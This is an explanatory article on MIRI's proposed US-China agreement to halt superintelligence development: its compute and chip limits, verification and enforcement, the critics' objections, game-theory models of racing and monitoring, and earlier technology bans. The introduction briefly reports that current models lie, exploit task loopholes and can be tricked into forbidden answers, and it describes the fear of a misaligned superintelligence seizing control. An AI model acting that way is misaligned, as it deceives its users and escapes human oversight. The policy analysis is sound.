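# Objections to MIRI's proposed global halt on superintelligence: feasibility, cost and exit

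## What MIRI proposes and what critics object to

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though many AI laboratories say they intend to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, to bring about the halt. Its four authors work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They offer the fifteen articles as an example for governments to negotiate over and treat the numbers in them as best guesses.

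The proposal rests on a few facts about how developers make AI. They train a system through an automated process that adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve its output. Running the finished system, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference need computing power, or compute, and training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform.

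An automated process produces the weights, so engineers do not write the system's behaviour and cannot install a goal in it by hand. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will solve it before the first superintelligence is built. They point out that developers have failed at easier problems. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and the models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence would permanently take control from humanity and plausibly kill everyone, no matter who built it. They argue that a halt is justified even without certainty about this, because many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10% and governments tolerate nothing close to that from nuclear power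 or other hazards. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1% would weigh the drawbacks of a halt quite differently.

### What the agreement requires

A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a joint US-Chinese pause would fail within a couple of years, once the next developer reached the same point. The agreement therefore begins with those two countries and tries to recruit nearly all the others. The two form an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and which other powers may join later. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of keeping the registers of chips, coordinating monitoring and proposing changes to the technical limits. Either Council member can veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can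 unilaterally change a limit for thirty days.

Chips are easier to police than software, so the main rules concern hardware and how much of it a training run may use. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to fabricate them. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and MIRI suggests the same arrangement for the halt. The times in the table assume Nvidia's H100 chip running at half its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

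| Limit | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Time to reach it on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | The run needs approval and monitoring | About a week | Under two minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP, for post-training only | The agreement prohibits the run | About ten weeks | About 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | The agreement prohibits the run | About two years | Under three hours |

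The Strict Threshold is low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below the frontier to leave a margin in case training methods improve despite the ban. They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute, a proxy that inspectors can measure.

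Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training, and the agreement counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. Post-training has a separate limit because many large models are already free to download. Governments cannot recall those models but can try to stop people from heavily modifying them.

Anyone planning a training run between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds must report it beforehand and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing. The run may use only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist, and the Technical Body can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

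The agreement also restricts where chips may be kept, since these limits would mean little if people could train wherever they liked. No one may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The figure is based on the training limits, because 16 chips can reach the Monitored Threshold in a week but need two years to reach the Strict one. All owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are and are monitored, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

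Governments get 120 days to find and register every such cluster. The appendix on locating chips sets a slower timetable. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest only over the following two years. This seems hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the article. Scher and colleagues concede that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

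New chips would come under the same system from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no country builds up a stockpile. At the monitored sites, inspectors, cameras and power readings would show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with 2025 methods, so using slow cables is one crude way to block training while allowing inference. If inspectors cannot tell which the chips are doing, the chips must be switched off.

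Hardware rules alone would not be enough, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. A division of the Technical Body decides which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research is also prohibited. The text lists only categories and leaves their boundaries to the division, which can redraw them, subject to a Council veto. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers now work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

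Export controls set a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to countries that stay out. Sales of chip-making equipment need the Council's consensus even between parties, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Access to AI chips is also the main inducement to sign, since only parties may own and run them at scale.

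To investigate suspected cheating, the Council can call a challenge inspection, and the site must open within 24 hours. Each inspection requires consensus in the Council, which, read literally, lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence work, which the agreement expects both to continue independently, and on whistleblowers, who are offered protection and asylum.

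Parties would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council against anyone who keeps pursuing superintelligence, whether a member or not. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, a party may take what the text calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage and seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping. The other parties undertake not to retaliate. A state that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this condition goes beyond what they readily find in past treaties.

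### What stays allowed, and how the halt would begin

People could keep using existing AI services, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement takes effect, and factories would keep making AI chips. Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The agreement encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The Technical Body can also license individual projects above the Strict Threshold, for example in self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

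The proposal permits running existing models, which assumes that running them cannot do much to bring superintelligence closer. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not obviously seem able to bring it much closer. If the halt started after someone had trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, it would have to control inference too, which they expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

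MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its staged version, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. Next, they negotiate the limits and test the verification methods on each other before the full agreement takes effect. Two later stages are for solving alignment and the social problems that superintelligence would raise, and then for building superintelligence safely. MIRI calls the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

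### From the *TIME* essay to the agreement

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research. In March 2023 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published an essay in *TIME* magazine that called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the large chip clusters and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and this proposal drew most of the attention. From mid-2023 MIRI turned towards policy and communications.

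The next step towards a detailed plan was a May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). It compared four options: an internationally coordinated halt, a US government project racing for dominance, light regulation much as at present, and a standoff in which states slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher favoured the halt, but their immediate request was more modest. They wanted an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery that would allow a halt if governments ever decided on one. The agenda lists about 400 open research questions, and the later agreement tries to answer many of those about the halt, such as which chips need monitoring.

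*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, followed in September 2025. Its online supplement contains MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. MIRI credits the Technical Governance Team with helping on that text, and Scher and colleagues published the team's own version on 18 November.

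The book's draft and the agreement share much of their wording but distribute power differently. The draft created an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state had a vote. Its fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, approved challenge inspections by majority, so China or the United States could have been outvoted. Under the agreement neither can be, and both rely much more on their own intelligence services to learn what the other is doing. The change probably makes the agreement easier for both to sign but weakens the common inspectorate.

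The agreement also adds a whitelist of approved techniques, which gives inspectors something concrete to look for, since an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. It limits an unmonitored cluster's total memory as well as its speed, to make it harder to split a forbidden run across many small sites. In the book's supplement, MIRI advised against smaller measures that leave AI research running for now, but the November text includes the staged path.

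### Costs the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the halt would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors. It would also open some paths to authoritarian abuse, although they believe the present course carries more of that risk. They give no figures for these drawbacks, but accept them because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

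MIRI also acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", that the definition of AI it borrowed from a US Senate bill may be too broad, and that some AI researchers could lose their jobs. The agreement depends on AI development continuing to require enormous amounts of compute, and would not be robust to the success of an approach that needed far less. MIRI does not promise that verification and enforcement would hold, and says leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project elsewhere and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves. In the earlier agenda, Barnett and Scher described the halt more bluntly as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

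### The objections

Many critics first argue that China, the United States or some third country would refuse to sign an agreement, or would sign and cheat, because whoever reached superintelligence first might dominate the rest. Scher and colleagues agree that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt. They answer that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to do so, and MIRI adds that a crisis or near miss can produce political will quickly. Game theory can help assess whether a state would have reason to join and stay in, as can the record of earlier bans on weapons and technologies, the statements and conduct of the governments concerned, interviews with people who negotiate such agreements, and wargames.

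One technical objection is that the hardware limits would become too loose as training methods improve, and that people would evade them by smuggling chips and hiding data centres. If equally capable models can be trained with less compute each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or even 16 chips, will not stay safe. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to address the first problem, so the hardware limits depend on the part of the agreement whose boundaries are least settled. To assess this objection, researchers can measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, how many chips have evaded existing export controls, and how small a data centre investigators can detect.

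Civil-liberties critics object to inspecting private computing, monitoring researchers and limiting what they may publish. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. This comparison with a feared future does not show whether the surveillance would be lawful or kept within limits. Constitutional law and the powers the proposal grants are better guides to those questions.

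Another objection is that a halt lasting decades could delay medical treatments and economic growth that more capable AI would bring, and people would die in the meantime of diseases it might have cured. MIRI would allow narrow medical and scientific AI, which reduces the loss, but how much depends on how much of the benefit needs general systems. Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth and health vary a good deal with their assumptions.

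Other critics ask how the halt would end. The proposed agreement has unlimited duration, and MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions but sets no test for whether they have been met. Evidence on this question comes mostly from the texts of the competing proposals and from researchers' beliefs about how hard alignment is.

Some critics share MIRI's fear of misaligned AI but think a long halt is the wrong remedy. They would use tightly controlled AI systems, more capable than today's, to do much of the alignment research, and so would need a shorter pause. One such proposal is Plan A, published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which a US-China deal slows development, then pauses it, and superintelligence is reached in 2040. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems of this kind would be both trustworthy and capable enough. Others would have society build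 defences and adapt, as it has with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, such as biological ones, may be far cheaper to mount than to stop. There is little direct evidence on either dispute, so the stated judgements of the people involved, and what they say would change their minds, matter more here than elsewhere.

The opposite objection is that the agreement is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that seized a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the Strict Threshold within three hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would not by itself yield a superintelligence with current methods, but the government could keep training on the same chips. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues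 acknowledge this tradeoff. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the AI services that run on them, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to deter a breakout. How much warning monitoring would give depends on how quickly it detected a violation and how quickly the two governments could agree that one had occurred.

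## Game theory: when rival states would join a halt and stay in it

Many critics of a halt argue that each state gains by racing, whatever its rival does. If China stopped, the United States could win by carrying on, and if China carried on, stopping would be too risky for the United States. Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the Americans. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) concludes that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other has accepted limits too.

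In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a state whose leaders understood the danger would have no incentive to race. They think critics are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They concede that some government might take that bet. But they believe that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be global suicide, and that a leader who saw this would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.

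Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can separate the part of this dispute about the odds of extinction from the part about trust.

### How the fear of extinction changes the choice

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or halt without seeing the other's decision, and a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, kills everyone with probability p. Each state values the status quo at 1, winning alone at 3, losing at 0.5 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 1.75 on average if they survive. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

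| What happens | Payoff to the state | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It races and the other halts | 3(1 − p) | 2.85 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 1.75(1 − p) | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| It halts and the other races | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

At p = 0.05, the odds that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the reckless leader, racing is much better than halting. Even if both states race, the outcome is worth more to each (1.66) than a halt. This holds for any p below about 0.43, so in that range neither state has a reason to negotiate a halt.

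Between 0.43 and 0.67 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other halts or races, so without enforcement both race, even though both would be better off if both halted. Critics who say a halt is desirable but impossible usually have this case in mind.

When p is above 0.67, a state whose rival has halted does better by halting too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither state would gain by switching alone. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway faces the same danger of extinction whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. At p = 0.8, it gets 0.35 by racing and 0.1 by staying out.

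So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that enough fear removes the temptation to break a halt that others are keeping, but fear alone does not stop a race already under way, at least in this example. A state would prefer to stay out of the race only if its own entry cut everyone's chance of survival by more than 71%, say from 20% to below 6%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players always choose safety once the risk exceeds about 92%, but in that game the disaster hits only the player who took the unsafe path, whereas a disaster caused by a misaligned superintelligence would also hit states that had stayed out of the race.

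The boundaries also depend on how bad leaders think extinction would be, so two governments could agree on the risk and still disagree about the halt. With the payoffs above, a leader would accept up to a 67% chance of killing everyone for the prospect of winning alone, which seems reckless. If extinction counts as −17 instead of 0, the two boundaries fall to 4% and 10%. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk reason enough for a halt, but with these payoffs it is enough only for leaders who place extinction at least nine times as far below the status quo as they place winning above it.

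Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar results with a more elaborate two-state model. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and vary how much harm the states expect from a loss of control, how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. If the states expect enough harm, both pause, and if they expect little, both race. At levels in between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as people come to fear AI more. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called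 for a ban on superintelligence.

### Why shared fear still leaves a need for verification

In an assurance game, a state will halt if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the table, a state that puts p at 0.7 needs to be about 79% sure that its rival will halt, compared with 38% at 0.8 and only 7% at 0.95. Governments that put p very high could therefore manage with fairly weak verification. Governments just over the threshold would need strong evidence of each other's compliance, even though both would prefer the halt.

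In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would overpower a great power's armed forces, also gives states a reason not to race. If the assumption is right, losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the state that built it, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (their term for the assurance game) and that verification would resolve it. They expect inspectors to find verification fairly easy because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful because companies train their most general models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve ordinary customers, and often in the same data centres.

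Scher and colleagues also do not expect goodwill to be enough. They write that if countries declared their chips voluntarily, China would assume the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same about China. This is one reason they want inspectors to find and count the existing chips.

Two recent models find that competing AI companies may slow down or stop under some conditions, but may also race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing by both firms is always one stable outcome, and slowing down together becomes harder to sustain the longer it takes to detect a rival's acceleration. Firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress before they release a product. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. At low trust, both race until disaster. At medium trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both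 possible outcomes. At high trust, rational firms usually stop.

Faster detection can also backfire. Jack Clark (2026), summarizing *Racing to Ruin* in *Import AI 468*, explains that it reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so each firm may prefer to let the other stop first and follow only after seeing proof. Even faster detection makes stopping attractive again. Governments negotiating a halt could face the same difficulty, and agreeing on a start date would help.

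Verification cannot reassure two states that disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the danger, p, at 0.8 and the other puts it at 0.3. By its own estimate, the second gets 2.1 from racing alone, 1.23 from a shared race and only 1 from a halt, so it races whatever the first does. The first expects this, and perfect inspections would only confirm it, so the first races too, although it thinks the result will probably be fatal.

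Yudkowsky and Soares want the frightened powers to change the doubter's incentives by making clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and would use force if necessary. To be deterred in the example, the doubter must expect a penalty greater than 1.1, which exceeds the whole value of the status quo. A coalition might well impose that on a small state. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the doubter were China or the United States, the threat would be much less credible and far more dangerous to carry out.

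### How long a state has to answer a breakout

A halt lasts for years, and a state that discovers a rival's breakout can start developing AI again. This prospect deters cheating only if the discovery comes in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much time states would have in a pause like the one in Plan A.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is copying methods the leader has already found. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. After the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely more on its own, slower research. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant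 speed a, closing a gap G takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where δ is the monthly rate of diffusion. The 12 months is an input that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, and he fits the rate of diffusion to match it.

Suppose the two countries then agree to pause for 36 months. They stop advancing AI capabilities and continue safety research, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The gap between them stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more computing power to use. It would catch the paused leader in 12 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart.

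Both countries also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the rival resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of catching it in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2), the same as from complying.

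Monitoring that would make m discoveries a month on average has a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months. As the window shrinks, m must rise to keep that chance at 32%, which raises the cost. Gan sets the cost for each country at 27 times m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's window falls below that at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would refuse to pay for it. The dates in the table come from changing one assumption at a time.

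| Assumptions | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

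The equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to keep. In the half-cost case, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because from then on the scheduled restart would come before a cheating state could catch up.

"Supportable" means only that both countries could rationally comply, since both racing also remains a stable outcome throughout. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. The required chance of detection depends heavily on these values. In the earlier two-state example with p = 0.5, a state that cheated would get 1.5 if it succeeded and 0.88 if its rival restarted in time, so the chance of detection would have to be 80%.

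His result also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In the same calibration, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would gain nothing from a breakout. The pause is most fragile if a state could make military use of even a brief lead.

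Deterring a rational government is also a lower standard than preventing a breakout. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring at the start, which neither country in his example would pay for. Someone who thinks a single success could kill everyone would insist on the stricter standard, but would presumably also value the halt more and pay more for monitoring.

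### What MIRI's rules would change

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause. MIRI's agreement would slow this because it lets the Council cap chip production. With no growth at all, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months indefinitely. A cheating follower in Gan's model can also run its whole research programme in secret, whereas under the agreement monitors would watch every declared cluster above 16 H100s, and a secret project would have only the chips its government had hidden. In the model, slowing the follower's own progress by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

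The research restrictions would ban publication and teaching as well as the research itself, which would slow diffusion by leaving a cheat less to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. The restrictions would also limit how fast anyone could find more efficient methods, if governments could enforce them. MIRI also wants to stop earlier than the leader does in Gan's main example, where AI already does the work of machine-learning engineers at the freeze, so a cheat's own systems can speed up its research.

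However, MIRI's halt might last for decades. If computing power grows at all, Gan's catch-up time eventually falls towards zero, and slower growth only delays this. A long halt would therefore need a very tight cap on chips, or monitoring that became cheaper or better over time.

MIRI's beliefs also weaken the threat Gan's game relies on, that if one country breaks the halt, the other will restart too. A state that thinks racing is suicidal gains little by adding a second racer. Gan finds a version of this problem when he puts his scenario's own risks into the game. With an 80% chance of catastrophe if both race, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout during the first six months. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. If development is much less dangerous, with a 28% chance of catastrophe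 in a race, the pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

MIRI would answer a breakout with sanctions, sabotage and, if necessary, military strikes on the violator's hardware. These could work even if it would be irrational for other states to restart AI development in response, but they risk war between nuclear powers, which Gan does not model. His dates are therefore a poor guide to how long MIRI's agreement would last. The relation between the response window and the cost of monitoring is more widely useful, because any threatened response has to come in time.

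### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan measures the cost of monitoring in money and staff. But Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also threaten its security.

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that might monitor it. The monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little else of military value that the rival would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the state can safely allow, no deal is possible. They also prove that if inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming, the two could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open itself up until any cheating would be detected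 at once.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The cases establish that this conflict between inspection and security recurs in very different settings, but not how often it is decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety.

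The trade-off is worst when an activity is small, quick and easy to disguise, or when it shares a site with other secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, a state needs a few large plants to produce the material for bombs but could turn it into weapons at many military bases. MIRI's agreement covers both kinds of activity. Large data centres resemble the plants, while research on training methods is more like weapons work, because a few people can do it almost anywhere and checking on it means examining what they know.

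AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres, with physical access to hardware and research projects and the right to question employees. Such inspectors could make it very difficult to hide a training run, but they could also take home the methods that a country would need to win the race if the agreement collapsed. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, China has more to fear from such inspections, because a state that controls its press and conceals much about its affairs has more for inspectors to find.

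MIRI's reliance on force adds to the problem. With a complete register of chips, each government would know where to strike. A state that feared a false accusation would have a reason to keep some chips off the register, even if it did not intend to cheat. The agreement avoids some of this by relying on each country's own intelligence services, which can gather information without the other state's consent. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the number of inspections. If these mechanisms could prove that a chip was running an approved model without disclosing what the model was doing, they would ease the trade-off considerably.

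### What a partial halt would buy

The models described here each have two players and treat each player as a single mind with settled preferences, but real states contain officials and companies that want different things. The models cannot predict which of two stable outcomes the states would reach. They also take beliefs about danger as inputs, and the only evidence of those beliefs is what leaders say and do. Because they have only two players, the models leave out every country that might stay outside a US-Chinese agreement.

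Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain around six months, assuming that China would take as long to catch up as it is now behind. Gan's argument about diffusion suggests that catching up could take longer, because a Chinese developer would have less to copy once the Americans stopped. A Substack essay, *America First*, suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. In Gan's analysis, the leader can also pause for a while without losing its lead, but in his main example the follower overtakes it after 12 months.

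In that scenario, a pause reduces the chance of a global catastrophe much more if the first country to finish makes the other's programme harmless. On that assumption, which Gan makes first, the leader can reduce the chance from 80% to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months and working on safety, and a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, the leader's pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%, and the joint pause leaves a 79% chance.

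Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted together, they would have perhaps two years to recruit the remaining countries before the next developer caught up. Nobody knows how much further that developer would then have to go to reach superintelligence.

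## Earlier bans on technologies and weapons

Earlier bans offer some evidence of what governments, companies and scientists do when a technology is both tempting and dangerous, whereas game theory takes each state's fears and temptations as given. MIRI's claim about these bans is modest. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on a draft of MIRI's proposed agreement, one of its drafters lists as precedents US-Soviet arms control, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. He wants listeners to conclude that states have done similar things before, but warns them not to think a halt would be normal or easy.

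The table compares those cases with others in which restraint came mainly from regulators or scientific norms. The information on how useful the weapons are and how hard they are to make comes from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which argues that AI is harder to restrain than any earlier weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses the biological convention's lack of verification. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described the taboo on germline editing, which alters genes that children inherit, in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. The last three rows draw on case studies by the research group AI Impacts, which Korzekwa (2023) summarizes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Solar geoengineering means cooling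 the planet by reflecting sunlight, and a human challenge trial deliberately infects volunteers to test a vaccine.

| Restraint | What people gave up | What makes a breach harder or easier | How it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (NPT, 1968) | A powerful deterrent, in return for access to nuclear power | A programme costs billions and takes years; inspectors can detect enrichment plants and nuclear material | Few states have the bomb, but North Korea defied international law to build one |
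| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Unreliable weapons that are hard to control | Moderate cost; no credible verification | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
| Chemical weapons (1993 convention) | Weapons of limited military use | Moderate cost; plants leave physical traces, and members can ask for challenge inspections | Syria broke it |
| CFCs (Montreal Protocol) | A market of about $10 billion | Substitutes make cheating less rewarding | Still in force |
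| Germline editing (scientific taboo) | Research that scientists judged too risky | Tens of thousands of people could do it alone; those caught lose funding and standing | Occasional breaches |
| Nuclear power (national bans and regulation) | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives | Construction is obvious from early on | Slowed since about 1970, much less in France than in the United States |
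| Solar geoengineering (scientific norms and activism) | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year in avoided warming | It would cost only $1–10 billion a year | Nobody has deployed it |
| Human challenge trials (medical ethics) | Covid vaccines perhaps a month or more sooner | Ethics boards must approve each trial | Rare; the first covid trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines |

### Valuable technologies that regulators held back

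In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that American regulators slow down drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. They think regulators often go too far, and that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. They argue that it would be absurd to slow down medicine and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone.

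Nuclear power is the most common example. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* cites the lack of new American nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023 (apart from those already under way) as evidence that one industry can stall while the rest of society advances. Bourgon calls the case an "unfortunate success" because he thinks the world gave up a great deal for little reason. But these examples are mostly national rules, and a country that makes housing expensive, for instance, does not have to worry about how much housing its rivals build.

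The AI Impacts cases are more informative about temptation because so much money was at stake. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, but utilities still complied. Korzekwa attributes this to social norms backed by enforceable regulation, and to the incentives of regulators, who get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Limiting use also slowed development. Nuclear plants became cheaper to build as engineers gained experience until around 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

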